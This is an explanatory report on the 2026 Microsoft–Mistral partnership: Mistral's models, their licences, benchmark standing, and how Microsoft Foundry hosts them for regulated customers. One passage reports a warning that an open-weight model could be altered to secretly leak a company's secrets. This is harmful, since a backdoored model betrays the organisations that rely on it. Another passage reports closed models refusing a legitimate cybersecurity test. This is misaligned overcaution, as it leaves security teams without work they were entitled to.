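# Mistral's models in Microsoft products for regulated industries under the July 2026 agreement

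## What Microsoft and Mistral agreed in July 2026

Microsoft is the American software company behind Windows, Office and Azure, a cloud service that rents out computing power and software over the internet. Mistral is a French developer of AI models, co-founded in April 2023 by Arthur Mensch, its chief executive. On 21 July 2026 the two companies announced that they were expanding a partnership that began in 2024. Their joint press release (Microsoft and Mistral, 2026) set out three parts of the expansion. Microsoft committed billions of dollars to using computing capacity that Mistral is building in Europe. Microsoft also added two of Mistral's latest models, Medium 3.5 and OCR 4, to its products for businesses. Customers would be able to run Mistral's models in Microsoft's cloud, on their own servers connected to that cloud, or on their own servers with no outside connection.

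The intended customers include banks, hospitals and manufacturers, and the headline offers them "frontier AI they can control". "Frontier" means the most capable models of the day. The offer responds to a European worry about depending on American technology firms. Dastin noted for Reuters, in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, that this worry became more urgent in June 2026, when the US government paused foreign access to two advanced models from the American developer Anthropic.

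Mistral is an obvious European partner for such an offer, but it is a small company for its field. AFP's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026) put its staff at 1,000. Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* reported that Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of around €21 billion ($24 billion), and put Anthropic's valuation at nearly forty times as much.

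### Weights, inference and hosting

A language model like those Mistral sells is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training is the slow, expensive process of adjusting the weights until the model predicts text well. Afterward, the weights stay the same unless someone trains the model further.

Running a model to answer a request is called inference. A computer loads the model's weights into memory, converts the request into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a reply, a fragment of a word at a time. Inference does not change the model, so a company can run the same one for years. For a large model, it requires GPUs, the specialised chips also used for training. The machine doing the work also normally needs the request in readable form, which is why it matters to a hospital or a bank who owns that machine and where it is.

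In a managed cloud service, the supplier keeps the model's weights on computers it runs. The customer sends requests over a network and usually pays by the amount of text. The customer doesn't have to buy chips or hire specialists, but its requests leave its premises, and the supplier decides which version of the model to run and how long that version remains available.

Self-hosting means that the customer runs a copy of the model's weights on its own machines. Requests can then stay on site, and the supplier cannot switch the copy off remotely unless the surrounding software allows it. The customer pays for the hardware, secures the system and keeps it up to date. It also needs a supplier willing to hand over the weights. Mistral lets others download and run its open-weight models, including Medium 3.5, under the conditions of a licence. OCR 4, which turns scanned documents into structured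 text, is not open-weight, and Mistral sells it only on commercial terms.

### The commitment to buy computing capacity

The only sum the companies mentioned is vague and concerns computing. Mistral is adding thousands of GPUs from Nvidia's latest generation, Vera Rubin, to its European sites. Microsoft will use part of this capacity to develop AI and to deliver its own cloud and AI services. It already combines its own data centres with leased buildings and capacity from other providers. The purchase also counts towards promises Microsoft made to European customers in 2025, which included a 40% increase in its European data centre capacity over two years, as Fortune reported at the time.

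The deal matters more to Mistral than to Microsoft. According to AFP, Mistral is investing €4 billion in data centres and aims to have 200 megawatts of capacity by 2027 and one gigawatt by 2030, roughly the output of one French nuclear reactor. In July, one site was already running outside Paris and another was under construction in Sweden. Mistral had earlier raised $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GPUs and 44 megawatts of computing capacity, according to CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs*. The 2027 target is more than four times that capacity.

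Neither company disclosed the value of the deal or how much computing power Microsoft has bought, and Mensch declined to discuss specifics with Reuters. The press release gives no end date. The best public account of the duration is *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?* (2026) by Nick Patience, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Futurum, which discloses present or past work for technology companies including those in the deal. Patience writes that Microsoft described the commitment as following the production of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips rather than lasting a fixed number of years. If so, the pace depends partly on Nvidia, which is not a party to the agreement.

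Patience compared Microsoft to an anchor tenant, a large tenant whose early commitment makes it easier for a developer to finance a commercial building. The comparison fits Mistral's statement to AFP that the deal gave it "greater visibility" to speed up the financing of its infrastructure business. Seven weeks later, Mistral announced its €3 billion funding round. Its chief financial officer told Landauro and Howcroft that Microsoft did not take part. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said in July that the computing deal brought no new stake in Mistral.

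Microsoft's purchase of computing capacity from Mistral is separate from its sale of Mistral's models. Microsoft can use the new GPUs for any of its services, and the press release does not commit it to running Mistral's models on Mistral's machines when customers use those models through Azure. However, Dastin reported that Azure customers would be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres, and presented this as an alternative to infrastructure under American control. Whether it is one depends on who can legally compel access to the data, not only on where the data centres are.

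### The partnership of 2024

Under the original partnership, which Microsoft announced in February 2024, Microsoft was to supply computing to Mistral, rather than the reverse. It would provide Azure supercomputers for training and inference, sell Mistral's premium models to Azure customers, and explore joint work on models for particular purposes, including models for the European public sector.

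Some of the terms became public because the British competition authority, the CMA, examined whether the partnership amounted to a merger. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Mistral had committed to using Azure and offering its flagship commercial models there for a number of years that the published text omits. Microsoft had put €15 million into convertible bonds, a form of loan that turns into shares when the borrower next raises money. At Mistral's valuation of the time, about $2 billion, those shares would have been less than 1% of the company. Microsoft had no board seat and no special veto. Mistral remained free to sell elsewhere, and its models were already on Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake. The CMA concluded in May 2024 that it had no power to review the partnership because Microsoft had not gained material influence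 over Mistral.

The European Commission had also said that it would analyse the agreement. ITPro's *Microsoft’s Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson first said the company had invested without taking a stake, and that Microsoft later clarified that the money would convert into shares. *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) interprets the absence of new shares in the 2026 deal as a careful answer to that scrutiny. This is plausible, but the companies gave no such reason in their press release.

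The British decision, however, does not clear the new agreement. The CMA ruled on the partnership "in its current form", partly because Azure supplied only a modest share of Mistral's computing. It also named customer-supplier relationships among the ways one company can gain influence over another without owning much of it. Microsoft has since become a very large customer of Mistral. Mistral expected to reach $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, so even a commitment at the low end of "multibillion", spread over several years, would be a substantial part of its business. Buyers who choose Mistral for its independence from American firms have reason to care about Microsoft's share of its revenue, regardless of any shareholding.

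Azure customers could already use Mistral's models as a managed service for more than two years before July 2026, so only part of the 2026 product offer was new. Microsoft added Mistral 7B, a small early model, to Azure's catalogue in November 2023. Mistral Large, then the company's flagship, followed in February under the 2024 partnership, with Azure as its first outside distributor. Industrial and medical buyers were already among the intended customers, and the announcement included endorsements from Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment maker, and Doctolib, a French health technology company that had tried the model on medical terminology.

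### The models and the three products

The new agreement brings Mistral's models to customers through Microsoft Foundry, Copilot Studio and Azure Local. Developers use Foundry, a cloud platform, to choose models and build applications with them. Business users use Copilot Studio to build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), picking a model from a menu. Azure Local is Microsoft's cloud software running on servers at the customer's own site.

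Medium 3.5 and OCR 4 both went into Foundry, but only Medium 3.5 went into Copilot Studio. Some press coverage confused these details. Stanciuc placed both models in both products, and AFP referred to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, although the companies had announced Copilot Studio, the separate software that administrators use to build agents. Microsoft offers the models worldwide, not just in Europe.

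The promise of disconnected operation applies to Azure Local. Microsoft and Mistral described three environments. In the cloud, Azure hosts the model, and the customer gets Microsoft's newest features and as much capacity as it can pay for. In the cloud-connected version, the customer controls the servers, which connect to Azure for services and administration when needed. In the fully disconnected version, the servers work without any outside connection, for sites that are highly sensitive or have to keep running when the network fails. Foundry Local, the software that runs AI models on these servers, is meant to give developers the same models, tools and programming interfaces as the cloud version, so they can build an application once and move it without redesigning it.

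The announcement is less specific about Azure Local than about Foundry and Copilot Studio. The companies named the models "now available" in those two products, but for Azure Local they mentioned only "Mistral models". Two informed readers interpreted this differently. Dastin reported that businesses on Azure Local could run Mistral's "open" models, which would exclude OCR 4. Patience wrote that both Medium 3.5 and OCR 4 could run on customers' servers, including offline, and considered OCR 4 the more interesting of the two. Developers of proprietary models seldom let them run outside the cloud, for fear that someone will copy them or use their output to train a competitor. A capable customer could already host an open-weight model such as Medium 3.5 without help, and in Patience's view Microsoft adds a supported way to do so.

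### Sales, sectors and the word "control"

Microsoft and Mistral will sell together, in Europe and elsewhere. They plan to pay for proofs of concept (small trials to test whether an application works), give customers credits to spend on Azure, and run workshops. Mistral will work through Microsoft's sales teams and partner companies, especially in financial services and manufacturing, according to Patience. Mensch told the Wall Street Journal that two-thirds of Mistral's customers also work with Microsoft, according to *Microsoft is deepening its Mistral partnership with a multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure deal* (Tolomia, 2026). For these customers, the agreement may mostly change how they buy the models. A trial that runs on free Azure capacity gives a customer little idea of what the same application would cost on its own servers.

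The promises to each sector are broad:

- Manufacturers can analyse production, quality and operational data on site, where delays, trade secrets, export controls or cybersecurity make the cloud awkward.
- Healthcare organisations can use AI in work where privacy, the location of data and the continuity of care are essential.
- Providers of critical infrastructure can keep their AI running where an interruption of service would be serious.

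The companies made no promise specific to banks. They listed financial services among the sectors they have in mind, and told regulated customers in general that data, operations and access controls could be fitted to their requirements. The text does not mention any law, supervisor's rule or certification that any of the products satisfies. A compliance officer would have to get that information from the contracts and the technical documentation.

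Mistral also has no privileged place in Microsoft's catalogue. Smith spoke of bringing "frontier European models" into Microsoft's sovereign cloud, its range of products for customers who want more control over their data and operations. Microsoft told Patience that Mistral is one option for such work, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than the standard choice, and that it will keep reassessing which model suits which task. Patience thought Mistral's real advantages were its fit with finance and manufacturing and its appeal to French and other European public bodies.

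Microsoft and Mistral did not define the "control" in their headline. They wrote of control over data, operations and business continuity, and of servers under the customer's control, without stating which of these comes with which product. Two months later, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, published by Mistral alone, listed four things that a customer should retain: data that stays within the organisation, models that it can control and customise, private and predictable computing power, and working systems that it can fully control and audit. Microsoft has not adopted that list, and a managed service would have trouble meeting it, starting with the requirement that data stay within the organisation.

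Patience advised buyers to distinguish what they could deploy in July from the full customisation and control that the announcement implied. He reported that access to Mistral's models in Foundry was for inference only, and that customers could supply the models with their own documents and tune them, but could not use the full distillation tools that Microsoft offers for its own models. Distillation trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. His statements about inference and tuning are hard to reconcile, because tuning normally changes a model's weights and inference does not. Customers can also have one kind of control without the others. A bank might have a firm commitment that its requests stay within the EU, and still find that the supplier has withdrawn the version of the model on which it built and tested its application.

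## Which Mistral models are offered, and what "frontier" and "open-weight" mean

Microsoft added Medium 3.5 and OCR 4 to its range of Mistral models in July 2026. On 29 October 2026, Mistral released the weights of a much larger model, Large 4, and Microsoft added it to Foundry as a preview the same day. Mistral now recommends that new customers build on Large 4 rather than Medium 3.5, the main model in the July announcement.

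### Medium 3.5

Medium 3.5 is a general-purpose language model that Mistral released in April 2026. According to Mistral's model card, the technical page that accompanies the weights, it has 128 billion parameters, accepts text and images, and answers in text. It replaced separate models for conversation, reasoning and programming. A developer can turn on reasoning for a difficult request or leave it off for a quick reply. With reasoning on, the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. It handles dozens of languages, including English, French, German, Spanish and Italian.

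Medium 3.5 has a context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, of 256,000 tokens, or several hundred pages of English. A token is a word or part of one. Foundry customers may get less. In August 2026, Microsoft's Foundry catalogue page *Mistral* listed the model with a window of 128,000 tokens and a limit of about 4,000 tokens per answer. A hospital that tested Medium 3.5 on its own servers and then moved to Foundry could find that its longest patient records no longer fit.

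Mistral (2026) marked Medium 3.5 as deprecated in its documentation less than five months after Mistral and Microsoft presented it as one of Mistral's latest models. A supplier still runs a deprecated model for a time, but advises customers not to start new projects with it. The notice applies to Mistral's own platform, and Microsoft keeps a separate schedule.

### OCR 4

OCR 4 uses optical character recognition to extract the text of a scanned page, and it also records how the page is organised. The current version, OCR 4.1, marks the position of each paragraph, labels each block by its role, and gives each block a confidence score, according to Mistral's *Models Overview*. A bank that processes scanned loan applications could use those scores to send doubtful passages to an employee, who would see where on the page each one came from.

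Microsoft moved OCR 4 from preview to general availability in Foundry on 29 October, making it the first model from the July announcement with a confirmed production release there (Microsoft, 2026). The product is called "OCR 4 (latest)", but it uses the OCR 4.1 weights. Customers that validated OCR 4 during the summer should repeat their tests because the weights have changed.

### Large 4 and the mixture-of-experts design

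Large 4 has about 1 trillion parameters, roughly eight times as many as Medium 3.5. It accepts text and images and answers in text. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia GPUs in its own European data centres, using material in more than 160 languages, including every official EU language. Training took roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). The context window is a million tokens, and developers can choose from three levels of reasoning.

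Medium 3.5 is a dense model, which means it uses all 128 billion of its parameters to produce each token. Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters are in separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few experts to use for each token. Training determines how the work is divided among the experts, and the division rarely follows human categories such as law or medicine.

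About 52 billion of Large 4's parameters, or some 5% of the total, are active for each token. Mistral's first announcement gave 49 billion. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the higher figure includes the parts of the model that turn tokens into numbers at the start and numbers into tokens at the end.

Large 4 therefore needs less than half as much calculation per token as Medium 3.5, although it is far bigger. Mistral also charges less for it, at $2.10 per million output tokens against $7.50 for Medium 3.5 at its release. But the router may select any expert at any moment, so all of Large 4's trillion parameters must stay in memory. This suits a cloud provider, which can share the hardware among thousands of customers. A hospital that sends a few hundred requests a day to its own server might pay less overall with the smaller dense model. Dense models are also simpler to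 run and tend to be more dependable in production, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code*.

### Older models still on Azure

Microsoft's catalogue page listed 17 Mistral entries in August 2026. Fifteen were older models, some in several variants:

- Large 3, a mixture-of-experts model from December 2025 with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active
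- Medium 3 and Small, general-purpose models from 2025
- Ministral 3B and Ministral 8B, which are small enough for modest hardware
- Codestral, for programming
- Document AI, an earlier product for reading documents
- Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B, from the company's first years

All fifteen were generally available, while Medium 3.5 and OCR 4 were still in preview. But Mistral had deprecated Medium 3 on its own platform in May, and did the same to Large 3 at the end of October. A bank that wanted a general-purpose Mistral model with production support in August therefore had to pick one that Mistral was retiring or would soon retire.

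The two companies' lists also disagree in places. Mistral's *Azure AI* lists a June 2025 version of Small, while Microsoft's catalogue had one from March. A customer that must document which model it uses should record Microsoft's full identifier, not just the name.

### Open-weight, open source and available through an API

Developers of AI models often use "open" loosely. An open-weight model comes with downloadable parameters and a licence to run them. An open-source model, in the stricter sense, also comes with its training data and training code, so that outsiders can examine how the developer made it and could in principle reproduce it. A model available through an API, which lets programs send requests to a managed service, may come with none of these.

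A model can be both open-weight and available through an API, as Large 4 is. A bank that uses Large 4 through Foundry works with it much as it would with a closed model, because Microsoft holds the copy. The open weights also give the bank the option to run the same model elsewhere later.

Mistral's models are not open source in the stricter sense. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how much developers disclose, found published weights for Large 3 but no information about its training data, no training code and no scientific paper. Large 3's licence is nonetheless one of the most permissive in common use. Mistral advertises a "clear lineage" for Large 4 and has promised a detailed technical report, but neither would be a substitute for releasing the training data.

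Having the weights makes a model much easier for a customer to inspect. A bank can run one fixed version on thousands of its own cases, repeat the test a year later, and know that any difference comes from the cases or the surrounding software. It can also study the model's internal calculations, but it can't learn from the weights which documents the developer used in training, so it couldn't tell an auditor whether they included personal data or copyrighted books.

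It also cannot rule out hidden behaviour. In an interview reported by Nolan (2026) in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, raised this danger about Chinese models, saying that someone could adjust a model so that it leaks a company's secrets. But the same uncertainty applies to any open-weight model without published training data, including Mistral's. A bank that prefers Mistral's model for this reason is relying on its trust in the developer and on European law, and it would still be wise to limit which systems and networks the model can reach. Mistral's own catalogue features two Chinese developers' models, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

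Customers usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. A manufacturer might use its maintenance reports. If it has the model's weights, it can choose the fine-tuning method and keep the result, while through an API it can do only what the supplier offers.

A customer can also keep its own copy after the supplier withdraws the model, but must then update it itself. Mistral has observed that Large 4 could make attacks on other people's systems easier and plans to tighten its safeguards over the coming months. Cornelißen points out that organisations running the weights themselves will benefit only if they install the new versions. All of this requires the right to use the weights, which a large company generally does not have for Medium 3.5.

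### What a large bank may do under the licences

Mistral released Medium 3.5 under a Modified MIT License. The ordinary MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software, but the modified version withholds those rights from larger companies. Mistral's model card mentions "exceptions for companies with large revenue" without giving a figure. Mistral's *Modified MIT License*, as published with an earlier programming model called Devstral 2, sets the limit at $20 million of worldwide group revenue in the preceding month. LLM Reference's *Mistral Medium 3.5* gives the same limit for Medium 3.5.

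Under those terms, a large bank is not allowed to run, modify or redistribute the free weights. Creating a small subsidiary would not help, because the limit applies to consolidated revenue. Getting a modified version from a consultant would not help either, because the restriction covers derivatives from any supplier. The bank can ask for a commercial licence, but Mistral grants these at its sole discretion and does not publish a price. If the bank instead uses Medium 3.5 as a managed service, it pays for access and does not rely on the licence for the free weights.

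The exact limit matters more to mid-sized organisations. NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3.5* gives it as $20 million a year, not a month. A regional hospital group with revenue of $100 million a year would be under the monthly limit but far over the yearly one, so it should ask Mistral to confirm in writing which applies. If the limit is monthly, one good month could suspend a company's right to use a model it already runs if its revenue is usually just below the limit.

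Large 4's licence, which Mistral calls the Ecosystem Open-Weight License, is much more permissive for a bank. Cornelißen, who went through it clause by clause, found that it lets companies use, change, further train and redistribute the model, including commercially. It has no revenue limit or fee, but anyone who redistributes the weights must include the licence notice. 日本時事新聞's *仏ミストラル、最大AI「Mistral Large 4」の重みを公開 1兆パラメーター、商用利用も可* (2026) likewise reports that companies may run, alter and commercially use Large 4, and that only providers who offer it through an API need a separate contract.

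That exception covers what the licence calls "Model as a Service", which means giving third parties access to the model through an API or a hosted endpoint, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. A bank can safely use Large 4 to search its own files or help its programmers, and it can build the model into a narrow function such as sorting customers' messages. It is less clear whether a bank can offer a chatbot in which customers type whatever they like, because the licence does not define "meaningful" control.

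Banking and industrial groups should also check their affiliates, because a company that runs a model-hosting business, even through an affiliate, needs a licence from Mistral for any commercial use of Large 4. A banking group whose technology subsidiary sells hosted AI models to other banks could therefore need a licence for applications unrelated to that business.

OCR 4 is proprietary, so a customer has none of these rights by default and may do only what its contract allows. Aalborg University's *Models and Pricing* explains that Mistral divides its models into an "Open" tier, with downloadable weights, and a "Premier" tier, under a commercial licence.

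| A large bank's rights | Medium 3.5 | Large 4 | OCR 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the weights itself | With a commercial licence | Yes | Only if a contract provides for it |
| Alter the model | With a commercial licence | Yes | Only if a contract provides for it |
| Redistribute it | With a commercial licence | Yes, with the licence notice | No |
| Revenue limit | $20 million (monthly or yearly, depending on the source) | None | Not applicable |
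| Fee | By agreement with Mistral | None, unless the group sells model hosting | Commercial price |

Some older models also give a large bank more freedom than Medium 3.5. Mistral (2025) released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no revenue limit, and Mistral's *Model weights* lists the same licence for Mistral 7B and both Mixtral models. Ministral 8B has a research licence, so a bank would need a commercial agreement to use the weights in its business.

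### How close the models are to the frontier

The July headline used "frontier AI" without qualification, which suggests a comparison with all models, closed or open. In later announcements, Mistral often refers more narrowly to the frontier of open models. Test results from late October 2026 support the narrower claim for programming, but not the broader one.

| Test | What it measures | Large 4 | Strong open-weight rival | Leading closed model |
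|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5 | General ability, combining many tests | 26 | GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 32 each | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's code | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks that a coding agent carries out by typing commands | 41% | GLM-5.3, 40% | Claude Mythos 5.1, 60.9% |

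Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs the Intelligence Index. Large 4's score on the index is less than half that of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Several Chinese open-weight models also score higher than Large 4. This is the broadest of the three comparisons and the hardest to reconcile with calling Large 4 "frontier" without qualification.

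In programming, Large 4 does better against its open rivals, but its leads of one point on Terminal-Bench and 0.4 points on FrontierCode are too small to be strong evidence. FrontierCode is a private test run by Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, and Mistral published the scores for the open models. Mistral also reports a clearer lead among human graders who did not know which model had written which code. They preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 in 64% of cases, but to Opus 5.5 in only 22%.

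The lead among open models may also have been brief. According to Cornelißen, the Chinese developer Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open model by 4 November, with a score of 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Stock called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own chart shows it at 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. The index measures how well a model finds, reproduces and repairs security flaws in software. In one of its tests, the preview version of Large 4 scored 82%, while Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. The closed models' scores are therefore weak evidence of their skill, but a bank's security team might still prefer the weaker model that will do the work.

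Medium 3.5, the general-purpose model in the July announcement, has a weaker claim to the "frontier" label. Mistral's reported score of 77.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software projects, was competitive in April. labindex's *Mistral Medium 3.5* gives the model a score of 39 on the Intelligence Index. That score evidently comes from an earlier version of the index, since on the current version it would put Medium 3.5 well above Large 4. Mistral also tested the model on simulated customer service in several industries. It did well in telecommunications but, as The Decoder noted, fell far behind Anthropic's Claude models in banking, one of the sectors Microsoft and Mistral are targeting.

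There is little evidence from the other target sectors. Mistral judged the preview of Large 4 the best open model for financial and legal work in its own tests, and its launch charts did not cover medicine. Training on all the EU's official languages does not guarantee equal quality in Estonian and French, and Microsoft advises customers to test the languages and specialised terms they need. The programming and security scores are also weak evidence of how accurately OCR 4 reads a faded form or a doctor's handwriting.

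The gap matters more on longer and harder tasks. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to trace a suspicious payment through several systems, and any error spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete about 60% of such investigations correctly. At 97%, it would complete about 22%. A small difference in reliability can therefore determine whether it is worth automating a long task like this one, rewriting old banking software, or planning production across several factories.

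For shorter tasks, such as sorting messages, summarising a policy or drafting a routine letter, a model well behind the leaders may be good enough, and price or location may matter more. Large 4 cost an average of $2.06 per task on the Intelligence Index, less than GLM-5.3 at $5.01 but more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, at $0.60.

A site with no outside connection cannot use a model that runs only in its developer's cloud, so Large 4 competes there with other open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese. For a bank or manufacturer that will not use Chinese models, Large 4 may well be the most capable choice, because Mistral found that it significantly outperformed every other open-weight model from the US or Europe.

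## Microsoft Foundry: Mistral's models as a managed cloud service

In Foundry, Microsoft runs Mistral's models in its own cloud, and Mistral does not receive the customer's requests. A bank that uses a Mistral model this way therefore depends on Microsoft for the service's privacy, location and reliability. Microsoft promises less for models in preview, such as Large 4.

### The path of one request

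Suppose an insurer uses Large 4 to summarise motor claims. Its own application combines the driver's account and the garage's estimate with instructions for the model. The insurer controls this application and any records it keeps, and can remove names or medical details that the model does not need before sending the claim.

The application sends the text to an endpoint, a web address that accepts requests for one deployment of a model. In Mistral's instructions for Azure, the application identifies itself with a secret key. Microsoft runs the endpoint, and the insurer decides who gets the key. The insurer can also limit access to particular employees, programs and networks with Azure's identity checks and network isolation.

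Microsoft then filters both the request and the model's answer for harmful content. The customer can adjust how strict the filter is. Microsoft states in its privacy documentation that the filter's models do not store the text, and that it does not use the text to train generative models without the customer's permission. Insurers and hospitals should test the filter on their own material, because an honest description of an assault or serious injury could resemble the content it is meant to block.

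The request then reaches the servers that run the model. Microsoft hosts the models it sells directly, which it calls Azure Direct Models, in its Azure environment, with no connection to the services run by the models' developers. The developers cannot see prompts or answers, or use them to improve their products. The model stores nothing between requests.

However, an "Azure environment" can be in a building Microsoft doesn't own, since Microsoft also leases sites and will use Mistral's. An insurer that must list every company involved in handling its data should ask Microsoft which companies' sites may run its requests, and whether any of those companies counts as a subprocessor (a company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf).

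The answer passes through the filter and returns to the insurer's application. If the model is part of an agent, the answer may be a request to do something, such as look up a policy or approve a payment. The application can carry out the request or refuse it. In its announcement of Large 4, Microsoft advised customers to require explicit permissions and human approval for high-impact actions.

### What Microsoft keeps and who can read it

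Some optional features require Microsoft to store conversation histories, uploaded files or training examples. Microsoft keeps this data in the customer's own Azure account, within the geography of the customer's Foundry resource (the Azure object that holds model deployments). Microsoft encrypts the data, and the customer can add its own encryption key and delete the data at any time. An insurer that handles each claim as a separate request can avoid most of this storage.

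Abuse monitoring is the main way someone at Microsoft could read a claim. Software looks for signs that a customer is breaking Microsoft's rules of use and, if it finds any, may select a sample of requests and answers for review. AI models and other software normally do the first review, without storing the text. For human review, Microsoft puts the text in a separate store in the customer's geography. Authorised employees can open only material that is flagged or part of a suspicious pattern, and they need a manager's approval each time. For models deployed in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the reviewers are also located there.

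Microsoft's privacy documentation gives no retention period for these samples. A hospital that must tell patients or auditors how long a supplier keeps patient data should get a figure from Microsoft in writing.

Managed customers, generally large organisations with their own contacts at Microsoft, can apply for modified abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approves, it stops storing text for human review, but automated review may continue. Microsoft can still restrict an account if it detects severe or repeated abuse, and it may ask the customer to accept human review again. The customer can check whether the change is in effect in the Azure portal, where the "ContentLogging" property should be "false". Gosign, a German AI vendor, warns that customers cannot simply buy this exemption, because Microsoft must approve it.

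These rules may not all apply to Mistral's newest models, because Microsoft warns that models in preview may have different privacy practices, including for abuse monitoring. An insurer testing Large 4 would be wise to start with invented or anonymised claims.

### Deployment types and regions

Foundry treats the place where data is stored separately from the place where a model processes it. The customer first chooses an Azure region, a group of data centres such as Sweden Central, for its Foundry resource. Stored data remains in the geography that contains this region, which is often a single country. The deployment type then determines how far requests may travel for processing:

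- With Global Standard, Microsoft may process a request in any geography where it has deployed the model.
- With DataZone, it may process the request anywhere within one zone, either the United States or the EU.
- With a regional deployment, processing stays within the chosen geography, although Microsoft may move it between regions there.
- With managed compute, Microsoft puts the model's weights on virtual machines dedicated to the customer, who chooses and manages them.

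When Microsoft introduced Mistral's Document AI, it promised that no data would leave the Azure region the customer chose. However, its privacy documentation allows data to move much more widely in Global and DataZone deployments. Because marketing can obscure this difference, a compliance officer should rely on the documentation and the actual deployment setting.

Large 4 is available in Sweden Central through Global Standard and EU DataZone deployments. With Global Standard, a customer's stored data stays in Sweden, but Microsoft may process its requests elsewhere. EU DataZone limits processing to the EU, but not to Sweden. Microsoft also lists a price for a US DataZone, so it evidently plans to run the model in the United States too, if it does not already.

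Microsoft may add more regions. It launched Large 3 in December 2025 with Global Standard in one region, West US 3. By May 2026, Microsoft's list of the models it sells directly showed Large 3 in 30 regions, including France Central and Germany West Central, with DataZone in the US and the EU. Document AI had the same options. Neither model had a regional deployment on the list, so a French bank could store its data in France but could not require Microsoft to process its requests there.

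Customers in Britain, Switzerland and Norway can create a Global Standard deployment of Large 3 in their own countries, but the EU DataZone requires a Foundry resource in an EU member state. A Swiss bank that wanted to rule out processing in the United States would have to move its stored data from Switzerland to the EU.

There is less evidence about the two models from the July announcement. Gosign reports that Mistral Medium is available with processing in seven EU regions, and through a global endpoint that does not guarantee location. It describes a model that the platform itself sells and operates, which fits Medium 3.5 rather than the older Medium 3. The best guide to OCR 4 is its predecessor, Document AI. Customers can confirm the details for both models in the deployment menu of their own Azure account.

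| Model | Latest confirmed release stage | Where Foundry may process requests |
|---|---|---|
| Large 4 | Public preview (November 2026) | Worldwide, or within the EU or US zone |
| Medium 3.5 | Preview (August 2026) | Worldwide, or within the EU according to Gosign |
| OCR 4 | General availability (October 2026) | Probably as for Document AI: worldwide, or within the EU or US zone |
| Large 3 | General availability (August 2026) | Worldwide, or within the EU or US zone |

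Microsoft's pages listed conflicting release stages for OCR 4 over the summer. *mistral-ocr-4-0*, the model's catalogue entry, listed it as generally available, while the August list of all Mistral models still listed it as in preview. The October announcement resolved the conflict, but a customer that put OCR 4 into production before then should check which terms applied at the time.

No such announcement has followed for the general-purpose models. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) summarises the releases from Microsoft's Ignite conference in November, and neither Large 4 nor Medium 3.5 was among the headline products that reached general availability.

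Dedicated machines give customers the most technical control. Brady reported that Managed Compute had reached general availability. Mistral says customers can use its models on Azure through either a managed service that charges by use or "real-time endpoints" that run on GPUs the customer selects. Its August list of available models did not specify which of these options each model supported. Microsoft's May list mentioned managed compute for some models from other developers, but not for Large 3 or Document AI.

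Managed compute also gives the customer more to secure. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the older Foundry portal, says that the company scans the software containers of the models Azure sells for flaws that could leak data, but does not scan every model in the catalogue. Microsoft advises customers to put managed compute deployments inside a virtual network and to restrict which models their employees can deploy.

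Another gap is reserved capacity, which guarantees a certain volume of processing for a fixed price. Microsoft advertises it as a general benefit of the models it sells directly, including on Document AI's catalogue page, but in the May list it offered reserved capacity for several DeepSeek and Llama models and for neither of the Mistral ones. A hospital that expects a rush of requests every morning should test response times then.

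### Who sells the model and on what terms

Foundry's catalogue contains models that Microsoft sells directly and models that other companies sell through the Azure Marketplace, Microsoft's online shop for third-party software. Mistral has models in both groups.

Medium 3.5 and OCR 4 carry the label "Direct from Azure", and Microsoft also sells Large 3 and Document AI directly. Large 4 is very probably sold directly too, because it succeeds Large 3 and Microsoft announced its price. Customers pay for directly sold models through their ordinary Azure subscription, get support from Microsoft, and are covered by Azure's service-level agreements. These agreements set targets, such as the share of time a service must be working, and usually give customers credits if the supplier misses them. Microsoft's Data Protection Addendum, the part of its contract that governs personal data, covers the processing.

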